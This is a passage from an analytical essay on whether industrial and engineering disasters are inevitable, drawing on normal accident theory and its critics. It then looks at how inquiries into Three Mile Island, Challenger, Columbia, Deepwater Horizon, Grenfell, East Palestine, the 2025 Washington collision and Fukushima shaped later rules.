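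Much of this would probably have happened without the commission. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineering professor and one of its members, complained that his colleagues seemed unwilling to recognize that the industry had already founded INPO and that the regulator was already issuing new instructions. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, in which Congress's auditors reviewed eight investigations, found that most investigators agreed on the causes and that the regulator had known about many of the deficiencies for some time. Because several inquiries recommended similar things, it is hard to credit the changes to any one account. The President also rejected the structural change for which the Kemeny report was best known, abolishing the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

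### Whether to stop building in the meantime

A finding that an accident was inevitable under certain conditions doesn't settle what to do until those conditions change. A recommendation needed seven votes from the commission's twelve members. A proposal to stop new construction permits until the President and Congress had considered the findings failed with six votes, including Kemeny's, while four members voted against it and two abstained. A proposal to stop permits for plants too close to towns also failed, with six of nine votes. Kemeny wrote that eight members had supported at least one version of a halt. Pigford, who opposed a halt, wrote that the commission had "repudiated" the idea by eight votes to four. Both statements can be true, because only four members supported the strictest version.

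The members also wrote separate statements, in which they drew very different conclusions from the same evidence. Russell Peterson, the president of the National Audubon Society, an environmental group, wrote that the complexity of a nuclear plant, combined with ordinary human shortcomings, "will lead to a much more serious accident somewhere, sometime". Peterson saw accidents as inevitable by design and wanted the government to develop an energy strategy that did not need nuclear fission. Pigford thought the accident had proved that the safety equipment worked, and saw no basis for concluding that reactors were unsafe. Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona, thought the main unsettled question was which companies should be allowed to run reactors.

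The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought the commission's majority had failed to act on its own reasoning. In *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, he argued that if fundamental changes were necessary, the commission should have asked for a moratorium until they were in place. Representative Morris Udall said at the joint hearing, recorded in the U.S. Congress's *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980), that he had moved from opposing a moratorium to leaning towards a conditional one.

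A halt on new permits would not have made any of the 72 reactors then operating safer. It would mainly have put pressure on the industry and the regulator to change, so the disagreement was partly about whether they would change without it.

The Senate had adopted a limited ban on construction before the commission reported, and the House rejected a moratorium a month afterwards. The regulator still issued no new operating licence for about eleven months after the accident. American utilities ordered no new reactors for roughly three decades, but orders had already collapsed several years before the accident, so the slump was not simply a result of it.

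### Perrow's reading of the same accident

Perrow wrote a background paper for the commission, listed in *Charles Perrow CV* as "TMI--A Normal Accident". His conclusion was blunter than the commission's. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes this line from his book: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

In his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow observed that owners prefer some explanations of an accident to others. They would most like it to be unique, such as an earthquake that nobody could have guarded against, because then nobody is liable. Failing that, they would like it to be "discrete", meaning that one thing broke or one person erred and the company has fixed the problem. Babcock & Wilcox argued at a press conference that Three Mile Island was discrete because a valve had failed and the operators had not followed procedure. Perrow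 thought that no owner wants a category for accidents that will keep happening because of the nature of the system.

Perrow proposed that accidents are bound to happen in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled if disturbances spread quickly, steps must happen in a fixed order and there is little slack. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because the physics department can keep teaching if the sociology department collapses. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, because a breakdown stops production but everyone can see where it happened. Perrow put nuclear plants at the extreme of both properties.

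His argument that nobody can prevent accidents in such a system goes roughly as follows.

1. Something is always broken or in the wrong position. Unit 2 had one or two thousand valves, and its staff expected to find one or two of them wrongly set at times.
2. Nobody can plan for every combination of faults. A plant with 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million possible sets of three.
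3. Operators who face a new combination will interpret it as something familiar. Until they know which kind of accident they are in, they cannot know which instruction applies.
4. Tight coupling gives them little time to find out. The steam generators in Babcock & Wilcox's design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in some other firms' designs.
5. Extra safety devices add more parts, and so more combinations.

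He argued that training cannot solve this because operators have to do contradictory things. They should follow central instructions exactly, since improvising in a tightly coupled plant is dangerous, but they should also improvise, since nobody wrote instructions for the accident they are in. He gave an example from after Three Mile Island, when the industry told operators to keep the emergency cooling running. Some months later, staff at another plant followed this instruction and it proved dangerous, so the industry largely returned to the old one.

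In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued for abandoning only some of the systems in which accidents are inevitable. He compared systems by how catastrophic their accidents could be and how much the alternatives would cost. He would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricted some marine transport and DNA research, and kept and improved chemical plants and air traffic control. His case against nuclear power therefore also depended on the claims that a reactor accident could kill very many people and that the United States could do without reactors. Reactors supplied about 12% of American electricity in 1981, and Perrow pointed to more than twice that much unused capacity in other power stations. Someone who thought the alternatives were expensive or dirty could accept everything he said about accidents and still want nuclear power.

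Perrow also did not think inevitable accidents were a reason to give up. The end of the book, which CAIDA, an internet research centre, quotes on a slide, describes dangerous technologies as systems that elites built and that "can be changed or abandoned". After Fukushima, Perrow (2011) wrote that regulation, design and training could always do more, but that some complex systems were still "too dangerous to exist".

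### Are the accidents really unpreventable?

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, one of Perrow's most persistent critics, argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory covers very few accidents, that its terms are too vague to show which ones, that it is wrong in some crucial respects, and that it is of little use for policy. He argued in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that the theory doesn't fit even Perrow's central example, because management failures, especially failures to pass on information, explain that accident well enough.

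The dispute is largely about the Babcock & Wilcox warning. Perrow thought that investigators find warnings only because they know afterwards what to look for. Plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the manager who neglected the warning said he had given it a low priority because he had more urgent work. Hindsight does make earlier signals look clearer than they were. But the engineers who pressed for new instructions had identified the operators' mistake and warned what could happen if others repeated it, and one of them had investigated the earlier accident at the other plant. So Hopkins seems to be right that somebody could have prevented this accident. That does not refute Perrow's broader claim, since the next accident could come from a combination of failures that nobody had warned about.

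Hopkins's complaint about usefulness is harder to answer from Perrow's theory alone, because advice not to build something doesn't help people who already run it. Hopkins favours "safety case" regulation, which requires a company to identify its hazards and satisfy the regulator that it can control them. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) describes this as an implicit criticism of Perrow's pessimism.

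Researchers centred on the University of California, Berkeley, offered evidence that such pessimism is unnecessary. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which they called "high-reliability organizations" for handling great hazards with few accidents. They attributed this record to habits such as paying constant attention to small failures and letting people on the front line make decisions.

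The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks both sides argued badly. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), she, Dulac and colleagues point out that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. It is therefore not evidence that good habits make tightly coupled systems safe, but it is evidence that engineers choose how tightly to couple a system. Reactors can be designed in different ways, and removing a hazard can make a plant simpler, whereas adding a backup makes it more complicated. They also quote a footnote in which Perrow admits that he may have judged some industries' complexity partly by how often they had accidents, which would make his theory circular.

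If certain designs make accidents inevitable, the remedy is a different design. This is a useful middle position between the Kemeny Commission's call for better training and Perrow's call for abandonment, though engineers cannot always simplify a system without making it too expensive or unable to do its job.

Accident records cannot easily settle the matter. Leveson and colleagues note that nobody has accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon in more than 60 years, although Perrow's theory puts nuclear weapons among the riskiest systems. But even if the chance of a detonation were 1% a year, there would be about a 55% chance of going 60 years without one. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found so many near misses with nuclear weapons that he thought Perrow's theory explained them better than the optimistic theory did. Leveson and colleagues point out that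 one could read the same near misses as proof of luck or of good defences.

Nuclear power provides slightly more evidence. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another core melt. If the rate were one melt per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of this would be only about 1%, so the rate is probably lower. At the worldwide rate of about one significant accident per 6,700 reactor-years, the chance would be about 50%. The record is therefore consistent with the view that the reforms helped and with the view that another accident will eventually happen.

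### Accidents that nobody knew enough to prevent

The sociologist John Downer argued that Perrow had found only one kind of unavoidable accident. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), he described another, the "epistemic accident", which happens because engineers held a reasonable belief that turned out to be false.

Downer's example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot section of its cabin roof tore off. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had designed the metal skin to prevent this. Straps divided it into panels about ten inches square. A crack that reached a strap was meant to turn, opening a small flap that would let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, and engineers believed that inspectors would find any crack long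 before it grew that far.

But many tiny cracks had formed beside a row of rivets, and they joined almost at once into one crack that ran past the straps. Boeing had tested for fatigue by pressurizing and depressurizing half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number it expected in an aircraft's life, and found no major cracks. The test fuselage was new, properly glued and in a dry building. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had flawed glue between its metal sheets, and had spent its time in warm, salty air that got into the gaps.

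No test can reproduce every condition, so engineers have to use the theory they are testing to decide which conditions matter. Downer concluded that some of these decisions will inevitably be wrong, especially with new materials and designs, where engineers have little experience to correct them.

Epistemic accidents have different policy implications from Perrow's normal accidents. A normal accident comes from a freak combination of events that is unlikely to recur, and engineers learn little from it about valves or lights that they did not already know. An epistemic accident is likely to recur until somebody finds the false belief behind it, and investigators can then prevent the next one. Two de Havilland Comet airliners, for example, broke up within four months of each other in 1954. Aircraft makers therefore have good reason to change their designs slowly and to study every failure.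 After the Aloha accident, Congress funded research on ageing aircraft, and airlines changed how they inspected them.

The weakness of the category "epistemic accident" is that someone has to judge whether the false belief was reasonable. The National Transportation Safety Board faulted Aloha's maintenance, and a passenger later told investigators that she had noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded. Aloha replied that it had met the official requirements. A company with a mistaken belief will usually say that everyone shared it, so the label is only as credible as the evidence of what other experts believed before the accident.

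### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, where rubber O-rings should have sealed it. The morning was unusually cold, and cold makes rubber stiff. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected.

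President Reagan appointed a commission on the Challenger accident under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, which reported in June 1986. It called the joint's design faulty and the launch decision flawed. One chapter was titled "An Accident Rooted in History", because NASA had seen damaged O-rings on earlier flights, had failed to fix the joint and had come to treat it as an acceptable risk. But the commission thought the officials who made the final decision would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. It therefore described the accident as closer to avoidable than inevitable, even though the problem had been growing for years.

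The remedies matched this account. The Rogers Commission asked NASA to redesign the joint under independent supervision, set up a safety office that reported directly to the head of the agency, give astronauts a larger role in management, and fly no more often than its resources allowed. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and made most of these changes. Reagan also took most commercial satellites off the shuttle and approved a replacement for Challenger. With the new joint, no booster failed on any of the 110 flights that followed.

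The limit on the number of flights deserved more attention than it got. According to *Book Review*, which draws on the physicist Richard Feynman's account of serving on the commission, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers who worked on the shuttle put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200. NASA had planned to reach 24 flights a year. At that rate, the chance of an accident in a given year would be about 0.02% by the managers' figure, but 21% if the risk per flight were 1 in 100. At the higher risk, a loss within a few years would be very likely even if NASA fixed the O-rings.

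Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident, because a single component caused it and people had warned about the problem. Leveson and colleagues add that redundancy contributed to the accident. Officials relied on a backup O-ring, but when the main ring failed, it caused the backup to fail too.

After years of studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed that better-informed managers would have stopped the launch. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that managers had broken no important rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives. When O-rings first came back damaged, engineers studied the damage and judged it tolerable. That judgment became the standard for the next case, which was sometimes worse. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". By 1986 the people involved sincerely believed that some damage was normal, and the engineers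 who objected the night before the launch lacked data that counted as proof under the agency's rules.

Vaughan's account implies that replacing the managers would do little good, because their successors would work under the same schedules and rules and learn to tolerate the same deviance. On this view, a similar accident at NASA was inevitable as long as those schedules and rules stayed in place, and they were much harder to change than a joint. Downer thinks even this assumes too much, because it requires that someone could have recognized the deviance as such at the time.

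### Columbia

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost Columbia in similar circumstances. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. When the shuttle returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the hole and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven crew members. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. The design rules forbade this, but foam loss had never destroyed a shuttle, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. *Book Review* points out that several harmless impacts could show only that the risk was probably below one in five, not that it was acceptable. During the flight, engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

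The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, under Admiral Harold Gehman, reported in August 2003. It said it had recognized early on that the accident was probably not a random event, and judged that NASA's organizational culture had as much to do with it as the foam did. A chapter called "History as Cause", which Vaughan worked on with the board, compared the Challenger and Columbia disasters in detail. NASA had fixed the joint after 1986, but the safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money and information, and schedule pressure had returned. The board warned that without lasting changes another accident was likely.

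In this report, the board recommended two kinds of remedy, which correspond to different senses of "inevitable". It thought that NASA's organization had made an accident likely, so it asked for an independent engineering authority that could stop a flight, a safety office with its own budget, and schedules that matched resources. NASA could make these changes while the shuttle kept flying. The board also thought that some of the risk came from the original design, which was ageing and used obsolete technology, so it recommended replacing the shuttle as soon as possible, and retesting the whole vehicle if NASA wanted to fly it after 2010.

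In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced that the shuttle would finish building the International Space Station and then retire. NASA resumed flights in July 2005, stopped again for a year because more foam came off, and flew the last mission in July 2011.

The board's account made retirement easier to justify, but it was not the only reason. Bush wanted to send astronauts back to the Moon, and the shuttle was using much of the money needed for that. In 1986 the government had learned from the Rogers Commission how much engineers distrusted NASA's risk figures, but it still paid for a new shuttle. The country then relied on the shuttle to launch astronauts and many of its satellites, and hoped to use it for decades. By 2004 it had other rockets for satellites, and Russian spacecraft could carry crews to the station. The different decisions fit Perrow's rule better than they fit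 the idea that the board's account alone led to retirement, because the country had less to lose by giving up the shuttle in 2004.

NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia and lost none. Even if the risk of losing a shuttle had stayed at 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of that would have been 80%, so the safe flights do not show whether the changes to the organization worked.

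## What happened when inquiries said an accident could have been prevented?

Three weeks after a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) chair Jennifer Homendy called the derailment "100% preventable". She added, in remarks carried in Good Morning America's *NTSB on East Palestine toxic train derailment*, "Every single event that we investigate is preventable." In January 2026 she also called a midair collision over Washington "100% preventable".

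An agency whose job is to prevent accidents more or less assumes that they can be prevented. But if investigators describe every accident as preventable, that description can't be the reason new rules follow some accidents and not others.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 workers. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had supplied the cement meant to seal the bottom of the well. The cement failed. A pressure test showed something was wrong, but the crew explained the result away and replaced heavy drilling fluid with lighter seawater, which let gas rise. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the sea floor, then failed to close the well. According to Claims Journal (2011), BP's onshore officials later said they would have insisted on more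 testing if anyone had consulted them.

President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill a month after the explosion, and it reported in January 2011. The first of its conclusions listed in Rusch's summary for a Yale law journal was that the loss of the well "could have been prevented". But the commission also wrote, in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Safety First*, that the root causes were systemic and that a blowout "might well recur" without significant reform of industry and government.

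Members of the commission's team emphasized different causes. Its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, told reporters that poor management decisions "were the real cause". William Reilly, a co-chairman, asked whether a single company had blundered or a whole industry had become complacent. Because Transocean and Halliburton worked in almost every ocean, he "reluctantly" concluded that the problem was system-wide, according to University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011). Bob Graham, the other co-chairman, said that regulators had lacked "the capacity and will" to demand high standards.

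The commission wanted the government to make companies assess and reduce their risks, as Britain and Norway did in the North Sea, and to charge the industry for tougher oversight. Courthouse News reported that the commission also called on the industry to set and enforce its own safety standards. The model for this was INPO, which nuclear companies founded after Three Mile Island. The commission thought that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, was unsuited to the task. The institute founded a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 and kept it as part of its own organization.

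Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the best-known reform on 19 May 2010, three days before Obama created the commission. He would break up the Minerals Management Service, which both collected oil revenue for the government and regulated the companies that paid it. By October 2011, separate offices handled leasing, safety and revenue. The department had also issued new drilling rules in October 2010, before the commission published its account, so the account can't have caused those either.

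Congress did much less. The House passed an offshore drilling bill in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2012 Congress sent most of the pollution fines to the Gulf states for restoration, but this did not make drilling safer. The commission had also asked Congress to raise the low limit on oil companies' liability for damages, and Congress left it unchanged.

The well control rule of 2016 dealt most directly with the technical causes of the blowout. It set standards for blowout preventers and for the pressure margin that drillers must keep, and required checks by outside inspectors. The Trump administration revised the rule in 2019 after objections from the industry, keeping roughly four-fifths of its provisions but loosening requirements on inspection and monitoring. In 2023 the Biden administration tightened some of those requirements. The blowout led to binding rules, but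 because they came from an agency, not Congress, each new administration could change them.

### Grenfell Tower

Early on 14 June 2017, a fire started in a fourth-floor kitchen in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey public housing block in west London. It spread to the outside of the building, where a recent renovation had added cladding panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Seventy-two people died. Residents had complained about fire safety for years. In *The Blaze at Grenfell*, an undergraduate thesis on coverage of the fire in *The Times*, Burke (2018) notes that the local council threatened a residents' group with legal action in 2013. Burke also reports that 165 of 173 other buildings with this type of cladding failed tests.

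In October 2019 the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, under the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, reported on the night of the fire, and in September 2024 it reported on the underlying causes. In his statement on the second report, Moore-Bick said, "The simple truth is that the deaths that occurred were all avoidable." City AM's *Grenfell Tower fire* reported that the inquiry blamed "decades of failure" by government and the construction industry, and the "systematic dishonesty" of firms that made and sold the cladding and insulation. Moore-Bick said most of those responsible had contributed through incompetence, though some had done so "through dishonesty and greed".

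Much of the policy response came before that verdict. In May 2018 Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer whom ministers had asked to review building regulations, proposed a stricter system of oversight but no ban on combustible cladding. The government announced a consultation on a ban the same day, and a ban on using such cladding on new tall residential buildings took effect that December. The Building Safety Act of 2022 followed most of Hackitt's proposals. It created a regulator that must approve the design of a tall residential building before work starts and check the building before anyone moves in.

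Ministers acted more slowly when the inquiry itself asked for something costly. About two-fifths of Grenfell's disabled residents had died in the fire, and in 2019 the inquiry recommended that owners of tall blocks prepare an evacuation plan for each resident who would struggle to escape alone. The government rejected the proposal in 2022 as impractical and disproportionate. A new government reversed that decision, and a weaker version of the duty took effect in April 2026.

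In February 2025 the UK government accepted all 58 recommendations of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, nine of them only in principle. The largest change, a single regulator for the whole construction industry, needed new legislation, and the government's timetable ran to 2028 and beyond. Repairing existing buildings is the slowest task, and the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, warned in November 2024 that removing their unsafe cladding could take until 2035.

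An earlier fire suggests that the verdict alone was not enough. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a tower block in south London, killed six people. After the inquest in 2013, the coroner asked the government to review its confusing guidance on fire safety, including how fire spreads over outside walls. The government had not finished the review when Grenfell burned. Both fires led to similar findings and involved the same department, but far more people died at Grenfell.

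### East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, a train run by Norfolk Southern, one of the largest American railroads, derailed in East Palestine after a wheel bearing overheated. Sensors beside the track had measured the bearing at 38°F above the air temperature, then 103°F, and finally 253°F in East Palestine. The railroad's instructions were to stop a train at 170°F above the air temperature, so the second reading triggered no alarm, and the third came too late to prevent the derailment. Thirty-eight cars left the track, 11 of them carrying hazardous cargo. Three days later, officials released and burned the vinyl chloride in five tank cars because they feared an explosion.

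The NTSB's final findings, in *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024), attribute the late warning to the difficulty of measuring heat inside a bearing, the railroad's procedures and the distance between sensors. The investigators also found that burning the vinyl chloride had been unnecessary, and that the local commander had decided to do it based on incomplete and misleading information from Norfolk Southern and its contractors. An old type of tank car, the DOT-111, had made the fire worse. The board sent recommendations to 13 bodies, including regulators, the railroads' trade association, a chemical company and firefighters' groups.

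This accident was avoidable and had a named culprit. It also had a systemic cause, since the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) did not regulate where railroads put such sensors or how they maintained them (Progressive Railroading, July 2024). The large railroads had promised to space sensors an average of 15 miles apart and to stop trains at 170°F. According to Fortune (2024), neither step seemed likely to have changed anything. The gaps between sensors before East Palestine already averaged 15 miles, at about 10 and 20 miles, and Norfolk Southern already used the 170°F limit.

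Within a month of the derailment, senators from both parties, including Ohio's Sherrod Brown and J. D. Vance, introduced a Railway Safety Act. It cleared a Senate committee but never had the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and House Republican leaders did not bring it up, according to Axios' *Trump backs renewed push for railway safety bill* (2026). Republican leaders had said they wanted to wait for the NTSB's report, but the bill still did not move after the board published its findings in June 2024. That July the FRA (2024) said it had issued new rules, but Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg also asked Congress to pass legislation.

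Regulators did issue some binding rules. In 2024 they required two-person crews on most trains and made railroads give emergency services electronic lists of hazardous cargo. But the FRA had proposed the crew rule before the derailment, Congress had ordered the cargo rule in 2015, and neither rule dealt with the bearing failure that caused the accident.

The House took up the bill again in 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026), Republicans left it out of the draft of a large transport bill in May. President Trump, who wanted union support in the midterm elections, then endorsed it, and a House committee added it by 54 votes to 11. The railroads objected that it went far beyond the causes of the derailment. In FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*, Ian Jefferies, president of their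 association, also argued that 2025 had been the industry's safest year on several measures.

Their objection was reasonable for part of the bill. The bill would require two-person crews, but the train at East Palestine had three people on board. It would also improve trackside detection of defects, which does address the cause. The objection therefore supports narrowing the bill rather than rejecting it.

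Nearly four years after the derailment, the act is still not law. In July 2026 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, urged the Senate to attach it to a transport bill. *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026) reports that Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the committees responsible, was leaning against attaching it to a short-term extension of the existing transport law. Congress extended that law to 11 December without the act. *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026), written for the campaign group Transportation for America after the November elections, says the full House had never voted on the larger bill and probably would not before the new Congress met. The Democrat expected to lead the House committee from January wants to start from the same text.

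Norfolk Southern agreed in 2024 to pay $600 million to residents and businesses and more than $310 million in a settlement with the federal government. The settlements compensated people and punished the company but did not change the rules for other railroads.

### The Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Investigators could have blamed the collision on pilot error, because the helicopter was flying nearly 80 feet above the 200-foot ceiling on its route and its crew had told the control tower that they could see the jet.

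The NTSB instead emphasized that even a helicopter at the correct height could have passed as little as 75 feet below a plane landing on the runway the jet was using. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near the airport came within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times, including 85 times when they were much closer. These warnings were on record before the crash, but investigators counted them only afterward.

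At its final meeting in January 2026, the board blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for putting a helicopter route so close to a landing path and for failing to review the route or act on earlier recommendations. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) also criticizes the Army's management of risk. The board faulted reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other as well. Homendy said the public should be angry, "because for years, no one listened", as Skores and Muntean reported for CNN. The board approved about 50 new recommendations.

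The FAA had already dealt with the most urgent problem. In March 2025, after the NTSB's preliminary findings, it closed the stretch of the helicopter route beside the airport, a step that did not require a vote in Congress.

The wider remedy stalled in Congress. Aircraft in busy airspace generally have to broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out, but military aircraft had an exemption, and the Black Hawk was not broadcasting. Another system, ADS-B In, shows pilots the positions that other aircraft broadcast, and the NTSB had recommended it since 2008. The ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In and narrow the military exemption, passed the Senate unanimously in December 2025, before the board's final verdict. In February 2026, after the verdict was published, the bill failed in the House. The Pentagon had withdrawn its support, citing costs and security, and the bill did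 not get the two-thirds majority it needed under a fast-track procedure.

*Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that by 18 November lawmakers had agreed on ADS-B In but were still negotiating over military aircraft. They reached the final deal on 7 December, with the armed services committees of both houses taking part, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). Routine and training flights would lose the exemption, and the FAA would have a year to change its rules. Special high-security missions would keep an exception, according to an Associated Press report in Little Apple Post, *Moran celebrates safety reform deal to prevent another DC midair collision* (2026). Aircraft operators would have until 2031 to install ADS-B In. The deal is not yet law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends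 in early January 2027.

### Why binding rules followed some verdicts

| Case | Deaths | Binding change before the final report | Binding change after it | Main resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon | 11 | New drilling rules; breakup of the regulator begun | Well control rule of 2016, loosened in 2019 and partly tightened in 2023 | Oil industry |
| Grenfell Tower | 72 | Cladding ban; Building Safety Act | Duty to plan evacuations; other measures in progress | Ministers' worries about cost |
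| East Palestine | 0 | Crew and cargo-information rules, both planned earlier | None on sensors or bearings | Railroads |
| Washington collision | 67 | Closure of part of the helicopter route | None in law; a deal on the ROTOR Act | Pentagon |

All four inquiries named a culprit, so naming one does not explain why the cases turned out differently. Finding a systemic cause does not explain it either. The NTSB found weaknesses across the railroad industry and across the FAA, and Congress has responded very differently to the two findings. After Deepwater Horizon, proposals aimed at the whole system, such as an independent industry safety body and a higher liability limit, had less success than the technical rules.

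Organized opposition fits these cases better as an explanation, provided the opponents have a way to block the change. American railroads needed only enough senators to prevent a vote. Enough House members supported the Pentagon to stop the ROTOR Act, and the bill revived only after lawmakers who oversee the military had negotiated terms. In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass what it wants, and by 2022 the cladding manufacturers had few political allies. Even there, the recommendation that would have imposed costs on many building owners was the one that ministers first turned down.

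Opposition can't be the whole explanation. The coroner's request after Lakanal House faced no comparable campaign, yet the government made little progress on it. The number of deaths may have mattered more, since the two deadliest of the four disasters also drew the broadest support for legislation. But nobody can separate these effects with so few cases, which differ in deaths, opponents and political systems. East Palestine, for example, had both the strongest opposition and no deaths.

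How quickly changes happen and how long they last also depend on who has to act. The FAA could close a route and Salazar could reorganize an agency within weeks because they already had the authority. Such changes are easier to make than laws because they depend less on persuading opponents, but for the same reason they are easier to reverse, as the well control rule showed.

The verdicts probably had more influence on what the rules contained. The NTSB's finding about the limits of pilots' eyesight gave supporters of ADS-B In a direct link between the crash and the remedy, while the railroads could say that two-person crews had no such link. A close link makes a remedy harder to oppose, but the ROTOR Act still did not pass quickly, and the trackside sensors at East Palestine were just as closely linked to the derailment.

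## Can an account of an accident shield the industry from wider change?

Railroads and oil companies had to fight rules that somebody had already proposed. An industry has an easier time if few people see a reason to propose rules, which is more likely when they see an accident as a special case. Downer, who described the "epistemic accident", thinks this has happened after every major nuclear accident.

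*Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) asks why experts' safety calculations kept their authority after three reactors melted down at Fukushima in March 2011. Before then, people often quoted a risk of one severe accident per reactor in 100,000 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined total of about 14,500 years, so this figure implied about 0.15 severe accidents. There had been three, counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima once each. If the figure were right, the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 2,200.

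Now suppose we exclude Chernobyl because the reactor was Soviet, and Fukushima because its owners ran it badly. That leaves one accident, which is unremarkable, since even at a rate of 1 in 100,000 the chance of at least one is about 13%. In effect, Downer argues that people who explain nuclear accidents keep excluding them from the count for reasons like these.

The subtraction matters because officials who believe a meltdown won't happen have little reason to prepare for one. At Fukushima, workers borrowed flashlights from nearby homes to read the gauges, and the emergency plans didn't mention cooling the reactors with seawater. Japan's trade minister testified in 2012 that the regulator had rejected international standards for disaster response because it feared that adopting them would undermine public trust.

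### Four ways to disown a meltdown

Some experts denied that the calculation had failed, an argument Downer calls the interpretive defence. Every nuclear plant has a design basis, the set of conditions its engineers must prepare it for. The tsunami was about 49 feet high, and the backup generators stood 33 feet above the sea. The wave was therefore outside the design basis, and nobody had promised that the plant would survive it. The American Nuclear Society suggested that one could consider Fukushima a "success", given the scale of the disaster.

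Downer replies that choosing the design basis is part of assessing the risk, and that the choice here was wrong. *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) adds that geologists knew of a similar tsunami in 869 and had evidence that such waves came about every thousand years. If a wave of that size was enough to cause a meltdown, the yearly risk was about 100 times the quoted figure, and the risk over 40 years of operation was about 4%.

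People who use the relevance defence accept that the plant failed but argue that it was unlike others. The British columnist George Monbiot called Fukushima "a crappy old plant", while the inquiry set up by Japan's parliament traced the disaster to "ingrained conventions of Japanese culture". But General Electric designed the reactors in the United States, 23 American units were of the same type, and regulators had periodically reassessed the design and declared it safe. Downer also distrusts this defence because experts have used it before and been wrong. In 1983 the head of nuclear safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, wrote that the design used at Chernobyl made a meltdown like Three Mile Island's "practically impossible". After Chernobyl melted down three years later, Western officials called it "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident".

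According to the compliance defence, the calculation would have been right if people had followed the rules. In *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), James Acton and Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, documented a series of errors by the plant's owner and regulator, and concluded that the accident revealed no previously unknown fatal flaw in nuclear power. Downer accepts that people broke rules at Fukushima. But people break rules in every large organization, so in his view an assessor who ignores this makes the same kind of mistake as one who underestimates earthquakes. Rules also can't cover every situation, as Perrow argued about Three Mile Island.

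These failings matter most when the calculated risk is tiny. Suppose equipment failures alone would cause a disaster once in 100,000 years, and there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody causes one by breaking a rule. The real risk is then 11 times the risk calculated from equipment failures. Assessors do include some human error, as Rasmussen's team did, but it's much harder to estimate the chance that a company will hide cracks in its pipes. Downer compares accidents to crimes. Someone could have prevented any particular crime, but that doesn't mean a country can get rid of crime.

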